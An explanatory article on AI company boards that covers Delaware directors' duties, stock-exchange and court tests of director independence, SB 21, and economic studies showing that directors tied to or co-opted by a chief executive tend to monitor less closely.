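# Board composition and former operating executives on AI company boards

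## What does a board of directors do, and who sits on it?

A board of directors holds final authority over a company and supervises the executives who run it day to day. Most directors of a large company work elsewhere or have retired, and they meet only a few times a year. At a company that builds advanced AI, the board can replace the chief executive or delay a model that the chief executive wants to release. Whether directors would do either depends a good deal on who they are and on their ties to the chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, are both incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law sets most of the rules for their boards.

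### What the board decides

The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* places the business of every corporation "under the direction of a board of directors". In practice, executives make nearly all the decisions and directors keep a few for themselves. The most important is the choice of chief executive. *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide to its corporate law, lists hiring and firing executives and setting long-term plans among the board's decisions. In November 2023, for example, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, though he returned five days later. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, a study of AI startups by the law professors Fan and Nguyen (2025), notes that boards also approve pay, stock options and budgets.

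Some major decisions need the stockholders' approval as well as the board's. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 271. Sale, lease or exchange of assets*, a company that wants to sell substantially everything it owns needs a board decision and the votes of a majority of its stock. The board may still call off the sale after the stockholders approve it. No similar rule covers the release of a product, however risky. A product release goes to the directors only if the company's own rules require it or they ask to see it.

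The board's other main job is to oversee risk, and here it depends heavily on the people it supervises. Directors seldom gather facts themselves, so most of what they know about a product comes from the executives who want to sell it. The Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. This is sensible, because directors could not do the job without those reports.

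### Why owners and charities need one

Executives know far more about a business than the people whose money they spend, and they have their own interests, such as their pay, their reputation and keeping the job. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) argued that organizations can survive when the people who make the important decisions bear little of the financial result because managers propose and carry out decisions, while other people approve them and monitor what happens. They found the same arrangement in nonprofits, where the need for it is arguably greater because a charity has no owners to object when money is lost.

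A case from McDonald's shows how the division between directors and executives can fail. It is described in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (Laster, 2023), a ruling of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which had to assume at that stage that the stockholders' allegations were true. In November 2018, more than thirty employees saw David Fairhurst, the company's head of human resources, pull a female colleague onto his lap at a party. The company had a zero-tolerance policy, but the chief executive, Stephen Easterbrook, a close friend of Fairhurst, proposed that he lose half of his bonus for the year and sign a letter about his conduct. A committee of the board agreed. The company dismissed Fairhurst a year later, after another incident. Laster held that executives, as well as directors, have a duty to watch for warning signs and report them upward. In this case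 the directors knew about the misconduct, but they accepted a lenient penalty from someone with a personal reason to suggest it.

### Kinds of director

An inside director is a board member who is also a current executive of the company. An outside director holds no job there. An independent director is an outside director whom the board has found, under a stated legal test, to have no ties that would impair judgment. An affiliated director is an outside director with a family, business or past employment tie to the company or its management. A director can be both independent and affiliated, because the legal tests count only some ties, and some of those only for a few years.

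*McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024) describes a Meta board with nine members. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, was an inside director. Sheryl Sandberg became an affiliated director after she stepped down as chief operating officer. Meta required its outside directors to own at least $750,000 of its stock. Such rules are meant to make directors care about shareholders' returns, and they give them a personal stake in the product being profitable.

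Many directors are, or have been, operating executives, meaning people who run a company or a main part of it. The chief executive of another company who joins the board is an outside director, and may well be independent unless dealings between the two companies compromise that independence. Sometimes those dealings are the reason for the seat. A 1984 deal made Alleghany, a holding company run by Fred Kirby, the largest stockholder of American Express and gave Kirby a seat on the American Express board, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's ruling in *Oberly v. Kirby* (Walsh, 1991).

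A former executive of the company itself is an affiliated director. These directors know the business from within, but may have to judge old colleagues and decisions they made themselves. In a third case, a director later takes a job at the company and either becomes an inside director on starting work or leaves the board. The period before the move is awkward because a director who hopes for the job is still assessing the chief executive who could offer it.

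### Committees, the chair and elections

Boards hand much of their detailed work to committees. In Delaware, a committee may have as few as one member and can exercise nearly all of the board's powers, but it cannot change the bylaws or approve a matter on which stockholders must vote. Listed companies normally have an audit committee, which oversees the accounts and the outside auditor, and often legal compliance too. A compensation committee sets executives' pay. A nominating committee proposes candidates for the board. This role matters because a chief executive who picks the candidates in practice will eventually face a board whose members owe him or her their seats. Stock exchange rules reserve most of this committee work for independent directors, but a controlled company, in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors, may opt out of some of those rules.

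The chair runs the board's meetings and has the most say over the agenda. The chair can be an outside director or an executive. Greg Brockman, for example, chaired OpenAI's board until November 2023 while he was also the company's president. When the chair is not independent, the independent directors often choose a lead independent director from among themselves to run meetings without the executives present and take their concerns to the chief executive.

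In an ordinary corporation the stockholders elect the directors, and holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove them without giving a reason. If the directors serve staggered terms, stockholders normally need cause. A company's charter can change this balance substantially by giving one class of stock the right to elect particular directors, or by giving some directors more votes than others. Venture capital firms commonly ask for board seats when they invest in a startup, as Fan and Nguyen describe. At Meta, Zuckerberg owned 13.6% of the equity but held a majority of the votes, because insiders' shares carried ten votes each.

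Some AI companies choose their directors in less usual ways. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints and can remove the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, the operating company. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board.

A nonprofit generally has no stockholders. Its members elect the directors, or the directors choose their own successors. The Kirby case, which involved a family charity, shows how much the power to elect directors matters. For eleven years Fred Kirby was the foundation's only member, although its charter required three. He then secretly made his wife and four children members, and in 1986 they voted his three siblings off the board and took the seats themselves. The court agreed that he had broken the charter by leaving the vacancies open for so long. It upheld the removals anyway, because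 it found no harm to the charity and the members could remove directors at will.

### What directors owe, and to whom

The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves properly before they decide, and courts find a breach only where there is gross negligence. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the corporation and forbids them to use their position for private gain. A corporation's charter can exempt directors from paying damages for breaching the duty of care, but not the duty of loyalty. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a board's decision, even one that turned out badly, if most of the directors had no conflicting interest and acted carefully and in good faith.

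Directors' duty of oversight derives from their duty of loyalty. They must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious risks to their attention, and they must not consciously ignore what they learn from it. The leading modern case, *Marchand v. Barnhill*, concerns Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people (Atkins and Lockwood, *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*). In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let stockholders sue the directors because, on the facts alleged, the board had no system for monitoring food safety, which the court called "mission critical" for such a company. Even so, such claims remain very hard to win (Markel, Morduchowitz and Catalano, *A Director's Duty of Oversight after Marchand in "Caremark" Case*, 2022).

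Two suits against Boeing's directors show how far the duty goes. In 2021 the Court of Chancery allowed the first, which followed two fatal crashes, to proceed. The stockholders had obtained board papers and used them, Markel and colleagues report, to point to a lack of discussion of critical issues. In August 2026 the court dismissed the second, which followed an accident in January 2024 when a door plug came off an Alaska Airlines flight. The papers in that case contained detailed reports to the board on safety and manufacturing. The stockholders argued that the many reports were themselves warnings, and the court replied that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". This summary comes from *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, by Nelles, Traps and colleagues, who were Boeing's lawyers, though the outcome is not in doubt. Directors run a legal risk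 if they never ask about safety, but mostly do not if they ask, listen and then make a poor choice in good faith.

A company's legal form determines whose interests its directors must serve. In an ordinary corporation, they serve the company and its stockholders. A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, a public benefit named in the charter, and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both PBCs. The directors largely decide how to balance these interests. They meet their duty under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* if their decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest.

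Only stockholders can sue the directors over how they strike the balance, and those suing must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Members of the public cannot sue the directors over it, even if the company harms them.

The first Delaware ruling on these duties came in July 2026. A private PBC needed money, and one of the investors offering to provide it already had two designees on the board, so the board formed an independent committee to negotiate. The deal would raise the investors' holding from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued, and the court dismissed the case. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) explains the court's holding that PBC directors do not have to seek only the best price for stockholders when they sell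 control. By the same reasoning, a PBC board could probably either hold back a lucrative AI model for the public's sake or release it.

A nonprofit's directors have no stockholders to satisfy, but the state's attorney general can go to court on behalf of the people the charity exists to help. In the Kirby case, the court held that those who control a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets", but it declined to apply the strict law of trusts, which almost entirely forbids trustees from doing business with themselves. It upheld a share swap between the foundation and Alleghany because the terms were fair, even though Kirby headed both.

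### What is different about advanced AI

An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. Laster gives the example of a factory that can choose a cheaper process that pollutes more. The owners keep all of the extra profit but feel only a little of the pollution. In the case before him, a stockholder argued that Meta's directors should weigh harm to the whole economy because most investors own shares in many companies. The complaint contrasted the $5 billion Meta said it had spent on safety with the $44 billion it spent on share buybacks in 2021. Laster dismissed the suit because directors of an ordinary corporation owe their duties to the investors in that one company.

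A developer of advanced AI is in much the same position as the factory. If it releases a model early, it collects the revenue. If criminals then use the model to break into hospitals, the hospitals and their patients bear most of the loss. If the company delays the release, it loses sales and perhaps its lead over a rival, while the people the delay protects may never hear of it. Investors and employees who lose by waiting will tell the board what they think.

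Courts are unlikely to settle for directors whether to release a dangerous model. As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*). The Boeing ruling distinguished a board's failure to monitor legal compliance from its judgments about business risk, and releasing a dangerous but lawful model looks more like a judgment about business risk. Fan and Nguyen would change corporate law to require every AI startup's board to have a safety committee. That would at least bring the question to some directors before a release, though the answer would still depend on whom the board had appointed to the committee.

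## When does a director legally count as independent?

American law has no single definition of an independent director. The stock exchanges publish tests, which a listed company's board applies to its own members. Once a stockholder has sued, Delaware judges use a looser inquiry into whether a particular director could fairly judge a particular person. A court can find that a director who passes the exchange's tests is not independent, although a 2025 Delaware law, SB 21, has made that less likely.

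### The stock exchange tests

Most large American companies list their shares on Nasdaq or the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), which both require a majority of independent directors. Directors with certain ties cannot count as independent, and the board decides whether any of the others have a different tie that matters. Section 303A.02 of the NYSE manual requires the board to find that the director has "no material relationship with the listed company". Nasdaq Rule 5605(a)(2) excludes anyone whose relationship with the company would, in the board's opinion, interfere with independent judgment.

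A director who works for the company, or did in the last three years, cannot be independent. A former chief executive passes this test once more than three years have gone by since leaving. Under NYSE rules, past service as interim chief executive does not disqualify a director once that service has ended.

A director also doesn't count as independent if a close relative has been an executive officer of the company within the last three years. Under NYSE rules, close relatives are spouses, parents, children, siblings, most in-laws and anyone else who shares the director's home, apart from domestic staff.

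A director is also not independent if the company directly paid him or her, or a close relative, more than $120,000 during any twelve months of the last three years. Nasdaq raised its limit from $100,000 in 2008, and the SEC (2008), the federal regulator of stock markets, reviewed the change. The NYSE did the same to match the amount above which the SEC makes companies disclose their dealings with insiders, according to Hamilton (2008).

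Board fees of any size do not count toward the $120,000, and neither does a pension for past work. A relative's salary counts only if the relative is an executive officer. A director whose daughter earned $2 million a year as a research scientist at the same AI company could still be independent under these rules.

Both exchanges also disqualify people with recent ties to the company's auditor, and executives of another firm if one of the company's own executives helps set their pay there. Owning stock, even a large amount, does not by itself rule a director out because, as the NYSE explains, the concern is independence from management. A partner at a venture capital firm that has invested billions in an AI company may therefore count as independent, even though the firm may want the next model released more than the chief executive does.

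### When a director's firm does business with the company

The last fixed test covers payments between the company and a director's firm, and the two exchanges differ considerably on it. Nasdaq's rule applies if the director or a close relative is a partner, controlling shareholder or executive officer of the other firm. The director fails if, in the current year or any of the past three, either business's payments to the other for goods or services exceeded $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is greater.

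Suppose a director runs a software firm with $5 billion in annual revenue. The firm pays $400 million a year to use the models of an AI company with $40 billion in annual revenue. The AI company is the recipient, so the limit is 5% of its revenue, or $2 billion, and the director passes easily. If the AI company pays the software firm $400 million instead, the limit is 5% of the software firm's revenue, or $250 million, and the director fails.

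The NYSE's limit is $1 million or 2% of the revenue of the director's firm, whichever is greater, and it applies to payments in either direction. For the software firm, the limit is $100 million.

| Yearly payment | Nasdaq limit | Nasdaq result | NYSE limit | NYSE result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software firm pays AI company $400 million | $2 billion | Passes | $100 million | Fails |
| AI company pays software firm $400 million | $250 million | Fails | $100 million | Fails |

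Nasdaq's approach makes sense if the worry is that a recipient will depend on the money, but customers can depend on suppliers too. The software firm in the example spends 8% of its revenue on the AI company's models, and its products may not work without them. Its chief executive has good reason to stay friendly with the AI company's chief executive, who can influence the price, early access to new models and which customers get served first when computing capacity runs short. Even if the firm increased its spending to $2 billion, or 40% of its revenue, the director would still pass Nasdaq's test.

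The limit also rises with the AI company's revenue. A company with revenue of $10 billion could receive up to $500 million a year from a director's firm, and one with revenue of $100 billion could receive up to $5 billion. A very large AI company on Nasdaq could therefore describe the heads of several of its most important customers as independent directors, provided the rest of the board did not object.

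The NYSE's rule would disqualify most such directors, but it is lenient toward very large customers. A technology company with $300 billion in revenue could pay the AI company up to $6 billion a year, and its chief executive would still pass the test. But the NYSE's rule covers any current employee of the other firm, while Nasdaq's covers only those at the top, so a middle manager at an important customer might fail on the NYSE and pass on Nasdaq. Because the company chooses where to list, it has some choice over which directors qualify.

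### Audit committees, controlled companies and new listings

The SEC sets a stricter rule for the audit committee. Rule 10A-3, published in the eCFR as *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, forbids committee members to accept any consulting, advisory or similar fee from the company, however small. The ban also covers fees paid to a member's spouse or minor children, or to a law firm, bank or consultancy in which the member is a partner or executive. Members also may not be affiliates of the company, meaning people who control it, are controlled by it, or are under common control with it. Someone who is not an executive officer and owns 10% or less of each class of voting shares does not count as controlling the company. A director who owns more may still qualify, but the board has to consider whether the holding amounts to control.

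The rule is strict, but it is aimed at advisers and owners. FindLaw's *SEC Adopts Final Rules Requiring Listing Standards for Audit Committee Independence* notes that the rule applies only to current ties and does not cover other commercial relationships, which the SEC left to the exchanges. If the AI company were listed on Nasdaq, the head of the software firm in the example could sit on its audit committee.

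The exchanges exempt controlled companies from many of their independence requirements. On the NYSE, a controlled company doesn't need an independent majority on its board or independent nominating and compensation committees, though it must disclose that it is using the exemption. Nasdaq has a similar rule, and Meta qualifies because Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes. The exchanges therefore require the least independence from boards that face the most powerful executives. The usual defense is that a majority holder can elect whomever it likes anyway. Controlled companies still need an independent audit committee, because Rule 10A-3 does not exempt them.

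The NYSE gives a company that has just gone public a year to reach an independent majority on its board. Its nominating and compensation committees each need one independent member at the start, a majority within 90 days and only independent members within a year. The audit committee follows much the same timetable. A private company has no such duties unless it accepts them, as OpenAI did with the independence terms in its agreements with two states.

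### How Delaware's judges decide

If directors harm a company, the claim against them belongs to the company, and normally the board decides whether to pursue it. A stockholder who wants to sue on the company's behalf (a derivative suit) must first ask the board to act or show that asking would be futile. It is futile if at least half of the directors could not consider the request impartially. Many of Delaware's rulings on independence come from this stage of a case, when nothing has been proved and the judge works from the facts the stockholder alleges.

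*In re Oracle* came at a later stage. In January 2001 four directors of Oracle, the software company, sold shares. One of them, chief executive Larry Ellison, sold more than $894 million worth. In March the company announced disappointing results, and its share price fell 21% in a day. Stockholders accused the four of trading on inside information, and Oracle appointed a committee of two new directors to decide whether the company should pursue the claim. According to *In re Oracle Corp. Consolidated Derivative Litigation* (Strine, 2003), the committee's lawyers interviewed seventy witnesses, and its report ran to 1,110 pages. The committee concluded that Oracle should drop the case.

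Both members of the committee were professors at Stanford University. One of the accused directors also taught there and had taught one of the committee members. Another had given nearly $600,000 to the law school and to a research institute connected with the same committee member. Ellison had donated millions to Stanford and had discussed a $170 million scholarship program with the university. The committee replied that both professors had tenure, that neither raised money for Stanford and that none of the accused could have them fired.

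Strine, then a judge of the Court of Chancery, agreed that nobody dominated the two professors, but he refused to end the suit. He pointed out that if domination were the test, a director could investigate his own brother, as long as both men were rich and strong-willed. "Homo sapiens is not merely homo economicus," he wrote. People also act out of love, friendship and collegiality, and a professor who accuses a colleague and two major donors of a crime may lose standing at an institution that matters to him.

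A year later, the Delaware Supreme Court was more skeptical that social ties compromise a director's independence. Martha Stewart, the television host and founder of Martha Stewart Living Omnimedia, controlled over 94% of the company's votes. A stockholder sued her on the company's behalf, alleging that she had illegally sold shares in ImClone, a drug company, and thereby damaged her own company. The board had six members, and Stewart and her chief operating officer could not judge the claim impartially, so the stockholder needed to cast doubt on only one more director.

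In *Beam v. Stewart* (Veasey, 2004), a stockholder argued that three directors were not independent of Martha Stewart. One was an old friend of Stewart's. Another, Darla Moore, had attended the same wedding reception as Stewart and had appeared in a magazine article about their friendship. The third had contacted a publisher, allegedly at Stewart's request, about a biography that criticized Stewart. The court held that these facts were not enough, even together with Stewart's voting power. A stockholder has to allege facts suggesting that the director would rather risk his or her reputation than the relationship. Financial or family ties might be enough, as might an unusually close friendship or an earlier occasion when the director had given way.

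Part of the difference between the two cases is procedural. The law presumed that Stewart's fellow directors were independent, and the stockholder had to overcome that presumption with little information. Oracle's committee had to prove its independence and be "above reproach", and the stockholders had been able to question its members and see documents. Veasey noted that this difference could decide a case by itself. He also framed the inquiry as "independent from whom and independent for what purpose", so a director might be independent enough to approve a budget but not to decide whether to sue a friend.

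But the judges also disagreed about how directors behave. Strine thought that most would find it painful to accuse someone from their own circle. Veasey thought that outside directors, whose careers mostly lie elsewhere, would have more to lose by protecting a wrongdoer. A judge reading a complaint is not well placed to decide which view is right. Strine admitted that Delaware's courts had been inconsistent. They had doubted the independence of a chief executive's brother-in-law but accepted that of a director whose cousin was a manager at the company and sat on its board.

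### Airplanes and college buildings

Cleary Gottlieb's *The Delaware Courts’ Evolving View of Director Independence* says that Delaware courts traditionally looked mainly at financial ties and set a high bar for finding that friendship compromised a director's independence. They lowered that bar somewhat after Strine became chief justice in 2014. In a 2015 case about an oil company run by the Sanchez family, the Delaware Supreme Court doubted the independence of a director who had been the chairman's close friend for about fifty years and also had business ties to him. The court contrasted this relationship with the "thin social-circle friendships" in the Stewart case, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Boards Should Be Mindful of Relationships in Assessing Director Independence*.

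In *Sandys v. Pincus* (2016), stockholders of Zynga, a maker of online games, wanted to sue its founder and controlling stockholder, Mark Pincus, and others over the defendants' sales of Zynga shares. One of the outside directors, Ellen Siminoff, owned a private airplane with her husband and Pincus. *Delaware Supreme Court Rules on Director Independence* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) reports that Strine took this unusual fact as a sign of an extremely close bond between the two families. Co-owners of a plane have to agree on money and scheduling, and people seldom share one with mere acquaintances.

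The court also doubted the independence of two directors who were partners at Kleiner Perkins, a venture capital firm that held Zynga stock. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal* puts the firm's stake at 9.2% of Zynga's equity. Zynga itself did not treat the two as independent under Nasdaq's rules, and the court gave that weight. It revived the suit by four votes to one, which Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Provides Guidance on Director Independence* calls an unusual split.

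In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the case about listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream, the tie was closer to gratitude. Midpage's *Marchand II v. Barnhill* explains that the lower court had found the stockholder one director short of the number needed to proceed. The parties disputed the independence of W. J. Rankin, who had worked at Blue Bell for 28 years and retired as its finance chief in 2014. The Kruse family, which ran the company, had promoted him over the years. Woodruff Sawyer adds that the family gave a substantial sum to a local college, which then named a building after Rankin.

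Rankin had once voted against the chief executive, Paul Kruse, on whether to separate the jobs of chair and chief executive. The lower court took this as a sign that Rankin could stand up to Kruse. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Strine (2019) wrote for a unanimous court that suing someone is a much more serious step than voting to change his title. The court found reason to doubt Rankin's independence and let the suit proceed.

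### SB 21

In *Sandys*, failing an exchange's independence test counted against a director. SB 21, which Delaware enacted in March 2025, presumes that a director of a listed company is disinterested in any transaction to which he or she is not a party if the board has found that he or she meets the exchange's independence criteria. A stockholder can rebut this presumption only with substantial and specific facts showing that the director has a material interest in the transaction or a material relationship with someone who does. If the transaction involves a controlling stockholder, the director must also meet the exchange's criteria as though that stockholder were the company.

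The presumption matters because the same law lets disinterested directors help shield a deal from legal challenge. SB 21 rewrote Section 144 of Delaware's corporation law to create safe harbors, which are steps a company can take to get this protection. Most deals with a controlling stockholder need either the approval of an informed committee of disinterested directors or a vote of the other stockholders. A deal that takes the company private needs both. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) explains that once the company has followed the procedure, a court cannot award damages against the directors, officers or controlling stockholder, or grant equitable relief, such as an order undoing the deal.

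Thomas Rutledge, a stockholder of Clearway Energy, soon challenged the law. He was suing over the company's $117 million purchase of assets in a deal with its controlling stockholder, according to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*. He argued that the safe harbors unlawfully reduced the Court of Chancery's powers, which Delaware's constitution protects, and that the law wiped out stockholders' existing claims. The law applies to past as well as future transactions, except where a case was pending or complete by February 17, 2025.

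On February 27, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*. According to Potter Anderson, the law firm that represented the state, the court held that SB 21 did not affect judges' powers in the way Rutledge claimed.

The main argument for SB 21 is that companies need to know in advance which deals will stand. In 2024, the Delaware Supreme Court held in a case about Match Group that a wide range of deals with controlling stockholders needed both an independent committee and a stockholder vote to avoid a full fairness review. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) credits SB 21 with restoring predictability after such rulings. The state also had a financial motive, because supporters feared that companies would incorporate elsewhere and stop paying Delaware's franchise taxes.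 *Open for Business*, by Bell, Kristy and colleagues, connects this worry, known as "DExit", with the court's recent rulings on the companies Tesla and Moelis.

*Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* (2026) notes that academic critics raised the constitutional objection while the legislature was still debating the bill. The ruling settled that objection but did not decide whether the law is wise. In its commentary, the NYSE warns that no list can anticipate every conflict and tells boards to consider all the circumstances. SB 21 gives the board's conclusion extra weight in court, although boards dislike telling a colleague that he or she is too close to the founder. If Zynga's board had found Siminoff independent under Nasdaq's rules, a stockholder challenging a deal with Pincus today would have to overcome the heightened presumption, and the airplane she co-owned with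 him might not be enough evidence to do so.

Stockholders will also find it harder to gather the facts they need. In the Stewart case, Veasey advised them to inspect the company's records before suing, since these might reveal cronyism in how the board chose its members. SB 21 narrowed the right to inspect those records. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Supreme Court* (2026) presents this as a limit on "vexatious" demands. Stockholders can generally still obtain board minutes and directors' independence questionnaires, but usually not emails, which are more likely to reveal a friendship.

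The presumption covers only companies with listed stock, so it would not have helped Rankin, because Blue Bell is private. The law is also written for particular acts and transactions, so it fits a founder's sale of one company to another much better than a claim that directors ignored a danger. The courts have not yet settled how far it reaches.

### What the tests leave out

Neither exchange's list includes friendship with the chief executive. A board could treat it as a material relationship. But the NYSE's wording concerns relationships with the company, and its examples are mostly commercial, professional, charitable or family ties, so a board could easily overlook a friendship if it wanted to.

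The independence rules usually don't cover shared investments either. If a director and a chief executive both put money into the same startup, the company hasn't paid anyone. The chief executive could even invest $10 million of personal money in the director's new business without affecting the $120,000 limit, which covers only pay from the company.

Under the listing rules, a former job at the company stops disqualifying a director after three years. Rankin had been retired for about five years when the Delaware Supreme Court ruled on his independence, so if Blue Bell had been listed, the bar on former employees would no longer have applied to him, despite his 28 years there. The NYSE's payment test covers only a director's current employer, so a chief executive who retires from a major supplier can count as independent immediately.

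The tests also don't cover what a director hopes to gain in the future. Ellison's scholarship program was never created, but Strine took the talks seriously because Stanford had reason to want the money while they lasted. The NYSE's rules don't count even a completed donation to a university as a payment, though the company may have to disclose a large one if a director is an executive of the university. A director might hope for a contract, an investment or a senior post at the company, all of which depend partly on the chief executive's goodwill. A director who expects to become the company's next finance chief can remain independent until starting the job.

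## Do ties to the chief executive weaken oversight?

Economists have tried to measure, mainly at large American companies, whether friendship, a shared past or gratitude for a board seat changes what directors do. Boards with closer ties to the chief executive tend to pay the executive more and react less to poor results. It is harder to show that these ties lower the company's value, and in some companies a friendly board may do better than a stern one.

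### How success erodes independence

Hermalin and Weisbach (1998) modeled the filling of a vacant board seat as a negotiation, open or tacit, between the sitting directors and the chief executive, in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*. The chief executive wants someone undemanding. His or her bargaining power depends on how good the board thinks he or she is compared with possible replacements, and the directors revise that opinion as results come in.

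After several good years, losing the chief executive would hurt the company, so the directors give him or her more say over board appointments, and the new directors monitor less closely. After bad years, the directors have more bargaining power and can insist on independent candidates. The model doesn't require anyone to behave badly. The board in effect accepts weaker oversight as part of the terms for keeping a valued executive, which may be reasonable at the time. But directors often serve for many years, and when the chief executive eventually makes a serious mistake, the directors who should catch it may be the ones he or she wanted on the board.

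### What a chief executive tells the board

Directors also advise the chief executive, and they can only give good advice if they know what is happening at the company. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models the resulting dilemma. A chief executive who shares information gets better advice, but the board can use the same information to monitor more intensively. Because an independent board monitors more closely, the chief executive may tell it less. A board that is friendly to management can therefore be best even for shareholders.

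A toy formula shows the tradeoff. It is only an illustration and does not come from Adams and Ferreira. Let m be how hard the board monitors, from 0 to 1. Let A be the worth of its advice when the chief executive is fully candid, and G the worth of the errors it would catch by monitoring as hard as possible. The board's value to the company is then

V = A(1 − m²) + Gm

The first part shrinks as monitoring rises, because the chief executive holds more back and the advice gets worse. Because m is squared, the first increases in monitoring reduce this part only slightly, and later ones reduce it more. The second part grows steadily. V is highest when m equals G/(2A), or when m is 1 if that fraction exceeds 1. The table gives V for A = 10.

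| | m = 0 | m = 0.4 | m = 0.8 | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G = 8 | 10 | **11.6** | 10 | 8 |
| G = 16 | 10 | 14.8 | **16.4** | 16 |

The best m rises in proportion to G, from 0.4 when G is 8 to 0.8 when G is 16. Once G reaches 20, the board should monitor as hard as it can, even though its advice will be poor. So where errors are very damaging, a company should accept a less candid chief executive to catch more of them.

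Much depends on whose losses the board considers. Suppose that catching an AI company's errors is worth 8 to its stockholders and another 8 to everyone else. A board that considers only the stockholders will choose an oversight level of 0.4. That choice is worth 14.8 to stockholders and everyone else combined, while the best choice would be worth 16.4.

The formula favors tough boards by assuming that they catch errors just as well when the chief executive has stopped telling them things. If silence hampers monitoring as much as it hampers advice, the formula becomes V = (A + Gm)(1 − m²). With A = 10 and G = 16, the best m then drops to about 0.4, and it never goes above 0.58, however serious the errors. In this version, a board with a great deal at stake needs information that does not come through the chief executive, for instance from its own staff or outside testers, because it cannot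 solve its problem by being stricter.

### Pay and dismissal

In *It pays to have friends*, Hwang and Kim (2009) studied the boards of Fortune 100 companies from 1996 to 2005. They compared directors and chief executives by birthplace, field of study, university, military service and industry. They counted a director as socially tied to the chief executive if the two shared at least two of these, or one plus a mutual connection on the board. By the conventional test, which covers money and family, 87% of the boards had an independent majority. The share fell to 62% when Hwang and Kim also treated socially tied directors as not independent.

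*Three Essays on Corporate Boards* (Kim, 2009), a doctoral thesis that includes a version of this study, gives the example of Cardinal Health, a health care company. In 2000 its board had thirteen members, ten of them independent by the conventional definition. One of the ten came from the chief executive's hometown, had graduated from the same university and had given the chief executive's son a job at his own firm. When social ties are also considered, only five of the thirteen were independent.

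Conventional independence made no significant difference to the chief executive's total pay. Where a majority of directors had neither kind of tie, pay was about $3.3 million a year lower, against an average of $12.8 million. Pay also followed results more closely. When shareholders lost 20%, these boards cut total pay by 18% on average, about ten percentage points more than boards that were independent only in the conventional sense.

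Hwang and Kim found that the extra pay was associated with slightly worse later results, including a lower return on assets over the next three years. This counts against the explanation that an unusually good chief executive, or one with an unusually hard job, might both deserve more money and benefit from a friendlier board. If that were the reason, later results should be normal or better.

The evidence on dismissal is weaker. The published abstract reports that poor performance had a stronger effect on whether a chief executive was replaced when the board had no social ties to them. In the thesis, a chief executive with a socially tied board was 3.7% less likely to leave in a given year. If ties made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 9% of the time. For the more important claim, that ties protect a chief executive after bad results, the corresponding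 figure is 18%, which most economists would consider weak evidence.

The measure of friendship is also crude. Two people born anywhere in the Midwest who both studied business count as tied even if they had never met before the director joined, while close friends with different backgrounds do not count. These errors usually make a real effect look smaller, so they don't account for the pay gap. It remains unclear whether directors were being loyal to a friend or had similar ideas about what a chief executive should earn because they had the same education.

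Kim's thesis also provides some support for the bargaining model. When a new chief executive took over, the average share of socially tied directors fell from 27.2% to 25%, since the old ties were to the predecessor. By the third year it had risen to 28.4%. The changes are small but in the direction Hermalin and Weisbach would expect.

### Directors who arrived later

A co-opted director is one who joined the board after the current chief executive took office. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, calculated the share of such directors at about 1,500 listed American companies from 1996 to 2010. The measure requires only two dates for each director and no guesses about friendships. On average, 69% of a board was independent and 47% was co-opted. The two shares were almost unrelated, so a board could easily have many independent directors and many co-opted ones.

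Coles and colleagues then measured how much a poor stock return raised the chance that the chief executive would be forced out. On a board of ten, having about three more co-opted directors than average weakened that link by almost two-thirds. On a fully co-opted board, the link nearly disappeared. Having three more co-opted directors was also associated with 7% higher pay for the chief executive, or about $345,000 a year, and with 3% more capital spending, though the spending result disappeared under a different statistical treatment of industries. The share of independent directors, which regulators care about, explained very little.

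The most telling comparison is between independent directors who joined the board before the chief executive took office and those who joined afterward. Boards with more of the earlier directors responded more strongly to bad results and paid the chief executive less, while boards with more of the later directors did the opposite, even though both groups had passed the same legal tests. Perhaps directors who hired a chief executive feel freer to admit that the choice was a mistake than directors who joined under that chief executive.

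Companies rarely admit to firing a chief executive, so Coles and colleagues treated every departure before the age of 60 as forced. This counts a 58-year-old who left for a better job as dismissed and misses a 61-year-old whom the board fired. The result also concerns how departures responded to returns, and at average returns departures were more common under co-opted boards. Co-option rises automatically the longer a chief executive stays, so it could just reflect long tenure, but most of the results held when Coles and colleagues removed the part of co-option that tenure explains. At a company whose founder is still in charge, nearly every outside director is co-opted on this definition, so the measure can't distinguish a compliant board from a tough one.

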